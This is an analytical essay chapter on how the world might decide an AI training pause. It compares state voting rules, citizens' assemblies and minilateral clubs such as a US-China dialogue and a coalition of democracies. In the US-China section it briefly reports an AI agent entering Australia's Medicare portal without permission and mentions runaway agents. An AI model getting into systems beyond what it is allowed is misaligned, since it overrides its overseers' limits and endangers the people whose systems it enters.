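A person's chance of deciding the world vote is their chance of deciding their country's vote multiplied by the chance that their country's block decides the world vote. If the second chance is proportional to the country's voting weight, everyone has equal influence when each country's weight is proportional to the square root of its number of voters. For simplicity, the table treats every inhabitant as a voter.

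| | Country of 9 million | Country of 1,400 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of deciding the national vote | 1 in 3,760 | 1 in 46,900 |
| Weight by population | 1 | 156 |
| Weight by the square-root rule | 1 | 12.5 |

On Penrose's assumptions, one vote per state gives a person in the smaller country 12.5 times as much influence as a person in the larger one, and weighting votes by population reverses that ratio. Applied to all 193 UN members, the square-root rule would give India 4.6 per cent of the votes, China 4.5 per cent and the United States 2.2 per cent.

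A country's weight is not quite the same thing as its power. Suppose three countries have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a decision needs 51. The country with one vote can complete a majority with the largest country just as well as the country with 49 can, so the two are equally powerful. *From a toy model to the double square root voting system* describes a remedy that Karol Życzkowski and Wojciech Słomczyński proposed in 2004, which is to keep square-root weights and choose the threshold that brings each country's power closest to its weight. An approximate formula for that threshold is

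½ × (1 + √N / S),

where N is the total population and S is the sum of the square roots of the countries' populations. For the UN's members in 2026, it gives about 55.5 per cent. Governments representing just under a quarter of the world's people could reach it.

The derivation's weak point is its assumption that people vote independently. If they did, the typical margin in a country of 9 million voters would be around 3,000 votes, and real national votes are rarely that close. People in one country read the same news and depend on the same industries, so their opinions are correlated.

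The answer changes if voters share a common lean. Suppose that events give every voter in the country the same probability p of saying yes, and that p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance that the other voters split evenly is then exactly 1/n. In the country of 9 million, a voter's chance of deciding the result falls from 1 in 3,760 to 1 in 9 million, and equal influence requires weights proportional to population. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) accepts that a citizen's power is also proportional to 1/n when everyone in a country votes the same way, though it still uses the square-root rule. In *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, Kirsch and Langner (2012) used models of magnetism, in which neighbouring particles tend to line up, to work out the best weights when voters influence one another.

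*Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (2016) concludes that the square-root rule "lacks robustness". Square-root weights do most for people's welfare if voters are independent, but weights proportional to population do most if everyone within a country agrees. Opinion on AI is probably closer to the second case, because a country's people share many hopes and fears about its economy and its rivals. Some defenders of the square-root rule reply that a constitution should last for generations and should not depend on a guess about how opinions will cluster. That is a reason to distrust any weights fitted to today's opinions, but the square-root rule also relies on a poor guess, that opinions will not cluster at all.

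Penrose's square-root rule may still be useful as a compromise between giving states equal weight and giving people equal weight. But his argument for it applies only to countries that vote as blocks. If India's members of a world parliament split along party lines, the argument is no reason to limit their number.

### Votes for money, and votes for stakes

The IMF, which lends to governments in financial trouble, gives each member an equal number of basic votes, which together make up about 5.5 per cent of the total. It allocates the rest according to each member's quota, the sum the member pays in, which depends mainly on the size of its economy. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, China 6.1 per cent and India 2.6 per cent. Per head, the United States therefore has more than 25 times as many votes as India. The most important decisions need 85 per cent of the votes,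 so the United States can block them alone.

The IMF has a reasonable case for giving more votes to members that contribute more money. It lends that money out, and rich countries would contribute less if the borrowers decided who got loans. An AI authority would have less reason to give votes in return for money, because it would mainly need inspectors and legal powers, which cost far less. If it instead based votes on each country's investment in AI, most votes would go to the states whose developers it was supposed to restrain.

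Weighting votes by how much a decision affects each member is closer to the all-affected principle. The International Coffee Agreement of 2007 gives 1,000 votes to exporting countries and 1,000 to importing countries, and divides each group's votes mainly by how much coffee its members trade. This works because the coffee trade can be measured. The stakes in AI have no such common measure, except for the risk of extinction. That risk is equal for everyone, so weighting votes by it would mean weighting them by population.

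The burden of a pause is much less evenly spread, and falls most heavily on countries with frontier developers. An AI authority could copy the coffee agreement by requiring separate majorities among states with frontier projects and among all other states. The first group would have only two members, so each could probably block any decision. A third country could gain the same power by starting its own frontier project, which a pause should not encourage.

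### Double majorities

Under a double majority rule, a decision passes only if enough states and enough people support it. The EU's governments normally pass a law if at least 55 per cent of member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, vote for it. Switzerland requires a majority of voters and a majority of cantons to amend its constitution. In 2020, 50.7 per cent of Swiss voters supported making companies liable for human rights abuses and environmental damage abroad, but the proposal failed because most cantons rejected it.

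A simple double majority of the world's states and people would require at least 97 states with more than 4,150 million people between them. Neither a large group of tiny states nor the seven most populous states could pass a measure alone, but either group could block one. The 97 smallest states, with 3.4 per cent of the world's people, could stop a measure that every other state wanted. If the threshold were two thirds on both counts, the 65 smallest states could block a measure, and so could India and China together, since they have 34.8 per cent of the world's people.

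Extra conditions therefore favour the status quo, as any supermajority rule does. They could protect developers from a hasty ban, or let a small minority keep a ban in force after it was no longer needed.

Under the "binding triad", an old proposal for the UN, General Assembly resolutions would become binding if the states supporting them represented large majorities of the world's states, its population, and its economic output or contributions to the UN. The United States pays 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget and China about 20 per cent. If resolutions needed the support of states paying two thirds of contributions, those two could together block a pause in AI development, and so could the United States, Japan and Germany. The proposal has made little progress, partly because it would require an amendment to the UN Charter, which every permanent member of the Security Council would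 have to ratify.

### A parliamentary assembly at the United Nations

In all these schemes, governments could do the voting. A UN Parliamentary Assembly would bring in elected representatives who could disagree with their own government. Democracy Without Borders, which coordinates a campaign for the assembly that began in 2007, suggests that members could at first come from national parliaments and have mainly consultative powers. Direct elections and greater powers would follow, until the assembly became a world parliament. The European Parliament developed in a similar way. National parliaments chose its first members in 1952, and voters have elected its members since 1979.

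The General Assembly could create a consultative body under Article 22 of the UN Charter, which lets it set up subsidiary organs without amending the Charter. But it could not give the new body any power to bind states that the Assembly itself lacks. A separate treaty could instead create a parliament, and the legal scholar Andrew Strauss thinks such a treaty could begin with 20 or 30 countries. That would be easier to start, but a parliament of 30 countries would have a weak claim to speak for the world.

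According to UNPA Campaign's *Support*, more than 1,800 current and former members of parliament have backed the proposed UN parliamentary assembly. Even if all of them were still in office, they would make up less than 5 per cent of the world's more than 40,000 national legislators. The Pan-African Parliament endorsed the idea in 2007 and the European Parliament in 2018, but governments have not created the assembly.

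Public support for a world parliament depends on the question asked. Democracy Without Borders' *Global public opinion on a world parliament* (2026) reports a survey the campaigners commissioned in 101 countries, which found 40 per cent in favour of a citizen-elected world parliament, 27 per cent against and 33 per cent neutral. UNPA Campaign's *Surveys* lists three others with majorities in favour, including a 2023 poll in 12 countries that found 62 per cent support for a UN network to inform national parliamentarians and hear their views. Such a network would be a much smaller step than a parliament. Farrar (2026), in *Who wants a world Parliament?*, objects that the 101-country question leaves out whether the parliament could overrule national governments. A 2007 BBC poll of about 12,000 people did ask about a global parliament with votes based on population and the power to make binding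 policies. About 37 per cent said they were likely to support it and 34 per cent said they were unlikely to.

Question wording also affects support for a world government. EJIL: Talk!'s *New Oxford/Dublin research* reports that in Ghassim and Pauli's 17-country experiment, 48 per cent supported one when the question gave no details, and 69 per cent did when the question described it as democratic and confined to global issues. People seem to care a good deal about who would control a world institution and what it could decide, but a short survey question can hardly settle those details.

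Support for a world parliament was highest in countries where people have the least say in government. In the 101-country survey, opponents outnumbered supporters in 16 countries, all of them democracies. Among the 30 countries with the highest net support, only three count as fully free. Democracy Without Borders suggests that people under restrictive governments may hope a world parliament would help democracy at home, while people in free countries may fear losing something they have.

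### The pause under each rule

Suppose the world votes on a one-year pause and only the United States and China oppose it. Suppose instead that only the seven most populous states oppose it, perhaps because they hope AI will bring rapid growth.

| Rule | Votes for the pause if only the US and China oppose it | Votes for the pause if only the seven most populous states oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 99% | 96% |
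| Square root of population | 93% | 81% |
| Population | 79% | 49% |
| IMF votes | About 77% | About 71% |

With a two-thirds threshold, the pause passes under every rule in the first case. In the second, it fails only if votes are allocated by population. With the IMF's 85 per cent threshold, it would fail in both cases if votes were allocated as they are at the IMF.

The population figures assume that each government speaks for its people. By V-Dem's estimate, autocracies, which voters cannot reliably remove, would cast about 72 per cent of votes weighted by population. If each state had one vote, they would cast about half, since V-Dem counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024. Weighting votes by population is meant to treat people equally, but it would give autocracies more power than one vote per state would.

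International law generally accepts whichever government controls a territory, so an unelected government can still commit its state to a treaty. Equal votes for states rely only on this authority. Weighting votes by population also assumes that each government represents its people's wishes. China's government would get 1,413 million votes on that assumption, which no competitive election has tested. Reducing the votes of unelected governments would also reduce the weight of people who already have no say at home, and would give China less reason to comply. Direct elections to a UN assembly would help only in countries whose rulers allowed free elections.

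Some groups might lose every vote. The United States and China, for example, could face 191 countries that regularly voted to restrict their developers and share out their chips and models. The economist Alessandra Casella has proposed storable votes, which let a minority save its votes for the decisions that matter most to it. Suppose A and B always vote against C, and each has ten votes to use across ten decisions. If A and B cast one vote each on every decision, C can cast three votes on each of three decisions and win those. On AI, this protection could defeat the pause. The United States and China have 21 per cent of the world's people, so if votes were allotted by population and the two countries saved theirs from three earlier decisions, they could outvote everyone else on the fourth.

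The bigger difficulty is that the two countries could ignore a vote of 191 to two and carry on training. The majority's power to respond would depend more on which countries were in it than on how many. A Dutch company makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips use, so the Netherlands and South Korea could make defiance harder by restricting exports. Taiwan produces most of the chips themselves but would have no vote because it is not a UN member, even though it has more people than 133 of the member countries.

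Giving the United States and China a veto would make decisions more likely to hold, but the other 191 countries could then block a pause and not impose one without both governments' agreement. If the two governments wanted a pause, they would need other countries to admit inspectors and turn away developers looking for somewhere else to train models. Those countries could ask for a vote on the terms in return.

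## Citizens' assemblies chosen by lot

Sortition means choosing the members of a decision-making body by lot. Ancient Athens filled its council and juries this way, and modern governments use it to recruit citizens' assemblies, in which dozens or hundreds of ordinary people study an issue and recommend what to do. Under any voting rule for states, governments speak for their people, including governments that nobody elected. A worldwide assembly chosen by lot would draw its members directly from the public. It could seat a Chinese factory worker and a Nigerian farmer on the same terms as a voter in California, which no election can do at present.

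### From the lottery to the report

An assembly on AI met in French-speaking Switzerland over two weekends in November 2025. It followed the usual procedure, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), published by the university centre that organised it:

1. Lottery: the Federal Statistical Office drew 7,000 addresses, balanced by age and sex. Of the people invited, 734 filled in a questionnaire, and 177 of those were willing and able to attend for four days. A second draw picked 40, with the odds adjusted so that the group resembled the region in age, sex, education and politics.
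2. Briefing: members agreed rules for their discussions, and a professor from the centre explained how AI works.
3. Questioning: members heard from further experts and two members of parliament, and put questions to them.
4. Discussion: facilitators led small groups, which identified eight clusters of issues and then cut them to five.
5. Vote and report: the whole assembly debated the groups' drafts, voted where it had to choose between them, and edited the text together on a large screen.

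Discussion before the vote may also help an assembly avoid cyclic majorities, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Christian List and three colleagues studied deliberative polls, which survey people before and after a process similar to an assembly's. They found in 2013 that participants' rankings afterward came closer to fitting a single line, on which each person likes options less the further they are from their favorite in either direction. The effect was strongest on issues that had received little public attention, so it may be weaker for AI now than it would have been five years ago.

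The Swiss members made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, an independent audit body and a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. They also asked for secure funding for AI research, naming EPFL as one recipient. Members rated the EPFL team 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, and they may have had good reasons to want the funding. But whoever arranges the briefing can influence the outcome without meaning to. An assembly on frontier AI would face the same risk if developers supplied most of its experts.

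### How well a hundred people represent the rest

Supporters of citizens' assemblies claim that members reach the conclusions everyone else would reach after the same study. Radio New Zealand's *Citizens assemblies* (2026) quotes the writer Max Rashbrooke, who suggests that 100 representative New Zealanders would probably reach conclusions similar to those the whole country would reach if it could fit in one room. This can be true only if the members resemble the population.

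Suppose a share p of the world's people would support a one-year pause in AI training after deliberating, and a simple lottery picks n members. The share of supporters in the assembly has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). If p is one half and the assembly has 100 members, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so 95 per cent of such assemblies would fall within about 10 points of the true figure. Population size hardly affects this error, so an assembly of 100 would be about as precise for the whole world as for New Zealand.

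A small assembly will often leave out whole countries. If 100 members are drawn at random from the world's population, a country with 0.5 per cent of that population, roughly Canada's share, has a 99.5 per cent chance of missing any given seat. Its chance of missing all 100 is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent.

| Members | Margin on a 50% result | Chance of no seat for a country with 0.5% of the world's people | Chance of a majority against a pause that 55% of people would support |
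|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 61% | 13% |
| 600 | 4.0 points | 5% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 0.7% | Under 0.1% |

Most organisers use a stratified lottery, which reserves seats for groups in proportion to their numbers. This guarantees women half the seats and Africa nearly a fifth, but 100 seats are too few for 193 countries, so small countries still have to share. Stratifying improves precision only slightly when most of the disagreement is within the groups. Suppose half the world lives in regions where 70 per cent would support a pause, and the other half in regions where 30 per cent would. Reserving 50 seats for each half cuts the margin of error only from 9.8 points to 9.0. If support were 90 per cent in one half and 10 per cent in the other, the margin would fall to 5.9 points.

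Stratification can partly correct for bias in who volunteers. In Switzerland, people with higher education made up 44 per cent of those who answered the questionnaire and 49 per cent of those willing to attend, but the weighted draw reduced their share of the assembly to 37.5 per cent. People on the political right made up 11 per cent of respondents, 7 per cent of volunteers and 8 per cent of the assembly. But organisers cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured. Only 2.5 per cent of the people invited were available, and they were probably more interested in AI than other people. The members were also regular voters, which the draw had not taken into account.

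### Why anyone else should accept the result

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that even a perfectly representative assembly would give non-members no reason to defer to it. Suppose an assembly votes 60 to 40 for a pause, and an engineer in Lagos who was not a member disagrees. The assembly's defenders say she would have changed her mind if she had attended, but 40 people attended and still voted no, so she cannot tell which side she would have joined. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019), Lafont calls obeying the assembly blind deference, because the engineer did not choose its members, cannot remove them, and may not share their values.

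Deliberation also makes members less like the people they are supposed to represent. The Swiss members reported a more favourable view of AI at the end of their four days than at the start, but the rest of the region had not gone through the same process. An assembly adds much only when its conclusions differ from what the public already thinks, and the public then still has to be persuaded.

One reply is that people often defer to juries and to legislators who know more than they do. Lafont can answer that voters choose their legislators and can vote them out. The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends lotteries because they give everyone an equal chance of serving. That is a real form of equality in a town, where many residents might serve at some point, but in a world assembly of 100, each person's chance would be about one in 83 million.

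A better answer is that deference need not be blind or complete. If the assembly had voted 90 to 10, the engineer would have good reason to think she would have voted with the majority, provided she trusted the briefing. She could also treat the result as advice and make up her own mind, which is close to how Lafont thinks assemblies should be used. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and in 2018, 66 per cent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. In 2024, Irish voters rejected two amendments on family and care that grew out of another assembly's work, though the government had changed the wording. Both times, the whole electorate made the final decision. No worldwide referendum exists to decide on a global assembly's recommendations, so Lafont's objection is strongest at the global level, where an assembly would be most useful.

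### What became of the recommendations

The first global assembly, in 2021, had 100 members and presented a declaration to the UN climate summit in Glasgow, which had no duty to respond. A second, on food and climate, began work in January 2026. No register of the world's addresses exists, so its organisers started with a map. *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026) explains that an algorithm picked places in proportion to regional population, with slightly more in regions threatened by climate change. Local organisations then looked for candidates near each place, and the organisers chose 105 of them. This method reaches people an online poll would miss, but it depends on whom the local organisations know.

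The members met online in 14 three-hour sessions, in working groups arranged by time zone. They came from more than 60 countries, so about two thirds of the world's countries had no members. Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* presents the members' 22 agreed "Calls to Action" as support for deliberation in communities, governments and international bodies. The assembly worked with Brazil's presidency of the COP30 climate summit, but the summit had ended two months before the first session.

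The European Commission has more power to act on advice. About 150 randomly selected citizens from all 27 member states gave it 23 recommendations on democracy, covering AI among other subjects, after a three-month process, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. The Commission said the recommendations would inform its work. An earlier European exercise in 2021 and 2022 included four panels of 200 citizens, which Fortune (2023) suggested as a precedent for a global assembly on AI.

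Advice seems to have the most effect when the sponsor controls the issue and the request is modest. In 2025, Britain's Department for Education commissioned classroom discussions of generative AI that reached more than 1,000 students in six weeks, though the students were not chosen by lot. Davies (2026) says in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the project led to changes in the government's standards for AI in schools. His organisation, Connected by Data, worked on the project and so has an interest in its success.

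Companies have run the largest forums. In 2022, Meta consulted more than 6,000 people in 32 countries about bullying in virtual reality. The following year, Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. Participants answered the same survey before and after talking in small groups online and questioning experts. Samples of that size have much smaller margins of error than a 100-member assembly, but Meta chose the subject and decided what to do with the answers. A forum on how chatbots should behave also doesn't settle how fast companies should build more advanced systems.

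### How much power the sponsors gave away

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale, the Democracy Levels, for comparing such exercises by how much of a decision the sponsor hands over. The scale runs from L0 to L5 and is partly inspired by the levels of automation for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the sponsor gives up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | OpenAI's decision to resume training in October 2026 |
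| L1 | It hears advice and interprets it as it likes | Meta's Community Forums |
| L2 | The process writes a full decision, which takes effect unless the sponsor amends or vetoes it by a procedure set in advance | An assembly's safety rules apply unless the board publishes a veto |
| L3 | The decision binds the sponsor, as long as it is feasible | An assembly decides whether one training run goes ahead |
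| L4 | Binding processes start automatically when a set condition is met | Meta's Oversight Board, for rulings on individual posts |
| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes | A constitution for AI with checks and balances |

The framework's examples at L2, L3 and L5 are hypothetical. Two of its authors work at Meta, but it still places Meta's AI forums at L1, along with the Oversight Board's advice on wider policy. It rates Anthropic's experiment with publicly chosen principles for a model as arguably L1. By the same definitions, the European panel and the global assemblies reach L1 at most. The Swiss assembly is harder to place because its organiser had no power over AI policy to delegate.

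A process can reach a high level on the scale without being democratic. Meta must follow its Oversight Board's rulings on posts, for example, but the board's membership was not designed to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also ask whether members are representative and well informed, whether the sponsor can bind itself, and whether the public trusts the process. They warn that moving up the scale too soon could commit people to a badly made decision.

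They think the case for handing over power is strongest when a decision harms or benefits outsiders who cannot easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense. A decision about a worldwide pause clearly meets both conditions.

### A global assembly and a citizens' track

Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, hope that a permanent assembly would counter the rivalry between states by educating and involving millions of people. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity to slow the development of dangerously powerful AI. Its independence from both developers and governments would make its conclusions more credible, but only developers and governments can stop a training run, so at least some of them would have to agree to obey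 the assembly.

The citizens' track is a more modest plan to connect public deliberation to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Campaigners launched it beside the Dialogue's first meeting in Geneva on 7 July 2026, as MLex's *AI rules need public input to avoid legitimacy crisis* (2026) reports. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, describes two layers, local community assemblies and deliberation across borders. "Docking points" would give both a fixed place in international meetings. For the Dialogue, these could include:

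- a chance to influence the agenda beforehand
- speaking slots in the main sessions
- a published account of how public views had affected the discussion
- a part for affected communities in checking whether governments keep their commitments.

An allied coalition is planning deliberative polls in more than 100 countries. The campaigners also hope to use the Geneva AI Summit, scheduled for 21 and 22 June 2027 according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. The requests are sensible, and the published account would make it harder for officials to ignore what they had heard. But the Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules, so even if every request were granted, the citizens' track could only advise a body that is itself advisory.

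### What would make the result binding

A political promise does not ensure that an assembly's proposals will be adopted. President Emmanuel Macron told France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, which had 150 members, that he would pass on its proposals "without filter". He rejected three of the 149, and the government and parliament then weakened many others. In 2021, the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

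A company could strengthen its commitment by writing it into its charter. It could, for instance, let an assembly decide whether its next large training run goes ahead. Ovadya and colleagues note that such a commitment might last for two years, or until a model passes a set test. They argue that sharing power this way may harm a company less than losing public trust or having to comply with regulation later. That may be true of rules about chatbots, but a developer that accepted a year's delay while its rivals kept training could lose far more. Its shareholders might also be able to reverse the charter change.

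In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of citizens chosen by lot has set the topics for citizens' assemblies since 2019. The regional parliament must debate the assemblies' recommendations and justify rejecting any of them, but it keeps the final decision, which answers much of Lafont's objection. A national parliament could adopt the same rule for AI, and its laws could bind every developer in the country.

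A worldwide decision would need a treaty in which the United States, China and other states agreed in advance to act on an assembly's answer. Governments would be more likely to accept this for a narrow question, such as whether there is the "strong public buy-in" that the *Statement on Superintelligence* requires before anyone lifts its proposed ban. An assembly would suit that question better than an opinion poll, which would measure people's views before they had studied the issue. The treaty could require at least 60 votes out of 100, so that chance alone would be unlikely to explain the majority. It could still let states keep the ban for safety reasons.

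Speed would also matter, since the 2026 global assembly took about six months from the draw of places to its last session, half the length of a one-year pause. A standing assembly whose members had already been briefed could answer sooner, but developers and governments would have longer to try to influence its members.

If an assembly's votes could stop a training run, its members would need protection from bribery and retaliation. A company with billions of dollars at stake would have a strong reason to bribe some of them, and because they would serve only once, they could not lose their seats for a bad decision. Replacing members often and keeping ballots secret would make bribery less reliable. Secret ballots would also let a member from an authoritarian country vote against her government's position, but they would not protect her from punishment for what she said in the discussion.

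## Small groups of leading states acting for everyone

Any worldwide procedure for deciding about AI depends on the United States and China accepting its results. The two governments could also decide by themselves whether to pause AI training, forming a minilateral club, a small group of states that makes arrangements among its members without the rest. A club's defenders might claim that it can act, that it has the right to act, or that it acts for humanity. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a club with the power to stop AI training may have no standing to speak for anyone outside it.

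### What a small group can do, and for whom

Small groups have fewer relationships to manage. Two states have one relationship, ten have 45, and the 193 members of the United Nations have 18,528. The Partial Test Ban Treaty shows how much this can help. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had argued about nuclear tests for almost five years, but in July 1963 they settled the text in under two weeks. They banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which spared people everywhere a great deal of radioactive fallout. They also opened the treaty to all states, and more than 100 soon signed.

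France and China refused to join the treaty and tested bombs in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The founders had dealt only with the part of the problem they could agree on, and had kept the right to test underground. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

A state needs nobody's permission to stop its own bomb tests or its own AI developers. People abroad who were hoping for new medicines would lose something, but they have no right to make American companies invent them. A group of states needs a much stronger justification to force a country outside it to close a data centre. It needs one too if it continues training that could harm everybody, because that exposes foreigners to a risk they never accepted.

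Even a club that stays within its rights may be acting only for itself. It has a better claim to act for humanity if outsiders authorised it. In November 1962, the UN General Assembly had called for an end to all nuclear tests, so the three powers were partly doing what other governments wanted. Accountability can also support the claim, if outsiders can punish the club or take back powers they gave it. Without authorisation or accountability, a club might still act as a trustee for outsiders, with a duty to look after their interests.

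Trusteeship protects outsiders poorly if nobody enforces the trustee's duty to them. In 1947, the United Nations made Australia, Britain and New Zealand trustees of Nauru, a Pacific island rich in phosphate. Australia ran the island and reported on it to a UN council. The trustees had the phosphate mined and sold it cheaply to their own farmers. By 1968, when Nauru became independent, mining had stripped about a third of the island. Nauru could not sue until then. It brought a case against Australia in 1989 and settled four years later for A$107 million. If a trustee of superintelligence did comparable damage, a court case decades later might come too late to help anyone.

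### The United States and China

The United States and China are the smallest group of states that could stop nearly all frontier training. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September 2026, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold another exchange by November on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for incidents. They did not settle on a name for the talks, which the White House announced as a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing as a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

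The agreement does not limit training or provide for inspections. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the preparatory talks did not cover American export controls on chips. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would call for a warning. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

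Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a common threshold for alerting each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into computer systems in either country without permission. That trigger would not have covered the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal, and a warning through the channel would have gone to Beijing, not Canberra.

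Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the meeting, Xi called for coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would make "joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what they would be or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

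Bessent was more specific about military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports him saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This would widen a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether officials also held the dialogue's planned November session. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

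Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. They could still be valuable, because a government that gets a prompt warning about a runaway agent is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Officials who already know one another could also negotiate a pause faster if a disaster changed their leaders' minds.

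The Shenzhen summit also gave outsiders a reason to worry about great powers speaking for the world. Trump and Xi joined President Vladimir Putin of Russia in a declaration that does not mention AI. The three promised to reform the United Nations and to supply more fuel "for the benefit of all nations", and agreed that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). In The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute in London said, "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, concluded that the three men agreed on little except that none of them should answer to anyone.

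### A coalition of democracies

A club of democracies would at least consist of governments that some voters can remove. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that its publisher describes as work in progress, makes a case for such a club. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. The first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice, for these reasons:

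1. The project would have to decide what principles its AI followed. Its governing board would probably keep the final say, and would therefore control that system and the later ones it helped to build.
2. If AI then improved itself quickly enough, the project would have superintelligence before anyone else. It might automate over 99 per cent of the economy, build an army very fast or disarm other powers without bloodshed.
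3. The project would then determine what happened to the world next. It could hand power back, but only if it chose to.

The argument assumes that developers can make AI follow the principles they give it. Forethought also grants that nobody knows how fast or how concentrated such progress would be. It thinks a private company is the least likely to rule the world, because the company's own government could take it over. Other countries might restrain a single government by threatening war or withholding parts for chip factories. They would have less chance of restraining a consortium of governments that controlled the whole chip supply chain. Adding members to the consortium therefore leaves fewer outsiders able to resist it, although it also makes a dictatorship within the consortium less likely.

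Forethought still prefers several governments to one, because the others can object if one turns authoritarian. It wants only democracies to govern the project, under an interim charter that they must renegotiate after a set number of years. By then, people would have thought longer about a permanent constitution and would have AGI to help design it.

Each member would have a fixed share of the votes. If votes followed population, a country could seize control by creating digital citizens or raising children in artificial wombs. If each state had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States, which would be unlikely to accept this. Forethought admits that fixed shares could become badly out of proportion as populations changed.

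The strongest reason for leaving most countries out is that a global democracy would require the United States to give up a great deal of power, and it might build AGI alone if campaigners insisted on one. Someone in Kenya who would have no vote in the project either way is probably safer with ten governments in charge than with one. China's likely reaction weakens this case. Forethought itself warns that excluded countries might steal models, cut corners on safety or attack the project's facilities. A coalition without China also could not impose a worldwide pause, though it could stop American developers and refuse to sell chips to Chinese ones.

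### Counting the people left out

Forethought also argues that excluding most of humanity is a smaller loss than it seems. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people increases representation by eight orders of magnitude, while extending it from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more.

On that scale, giving nine people a say alongside a dictator counts as much as adding 7.2 billion people to a coalition of 800 million, because both multiply the number of people represented by ten. Admitting India's nearly 1.5 billion people to a coalition of one billion would add only 0.4 orders of magnitude.

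Forethought uses the measure for moral diversity, where it makes some sense because a random sample of a few thousand people would already include most of the world's common moral views, and further members would add few new ones. But a coalition of democracies is far from a random sample, and might include nobody from China. Besides being unable to contribute their views, excluded people cannot object when the project gives its own citizens new medicines first, or decides that a one per cent chance of catastrophe is acceptable. Each excluded person loses that protection, so the total loss grows in proportion to their number.

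Forethought also argues that most beings who matter morally will live in the future, and that even a global democracy would not represent them. This may well be right, but people alive now can speak for themselves, and their claim to a say is no weaker because future generations are difficult to consult.

Forethought also fears that voters worldwide would be more willing to accept authoritarian rule than voters in the countries most likely to join the project. It cites a survey in 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents approved of military rule or government by a strong leader, compared with 31 per cent in the likely member countries. This large gap gives some support to a narrower club. But respondents were judging how to run their own country, and someone who would welcome a strong national leader may strongly oppose a foreign one ruling the world. And if nearly a third of the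 coalition's own citizens would accept such a leader, the project would need firm constitutional limits even with a narrow membership, and those limits would also make a wider membership less risky.

### Middle powers

Countries without frontier developers could form their own club. In January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers must act together or be "on the menu". He said Canada was working on AI with like-minded democracies to avoid having to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies. In 2025, Alex Amadori and colleagues had proposed a more ambitious plan, in which middle powers would begin an agreement to prevent superintelligence without waiting for the United States or China, and would use trade restrictions to get other countries to join.

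Their best leverage is over the supply of chips. Chipmakers rely on Dutch lithography machines, the German mirrors inside them, light-sensitive chemicals from Japan and South Korean memory. If the suppliers acted together, they could make it very hard for anyone to expand frontier training. But an embargo could not enforce a one-year pause, because it would not affect the chips already running in data centres.

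The United States could also retaliate. The Dutch machines contain American parts, and Germany, Japan and South Korea all rely on American troops for their defence. This kind of leverage also weakens with use. After Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea in 2019, South Korean firms found other suppliers and produced more at home.

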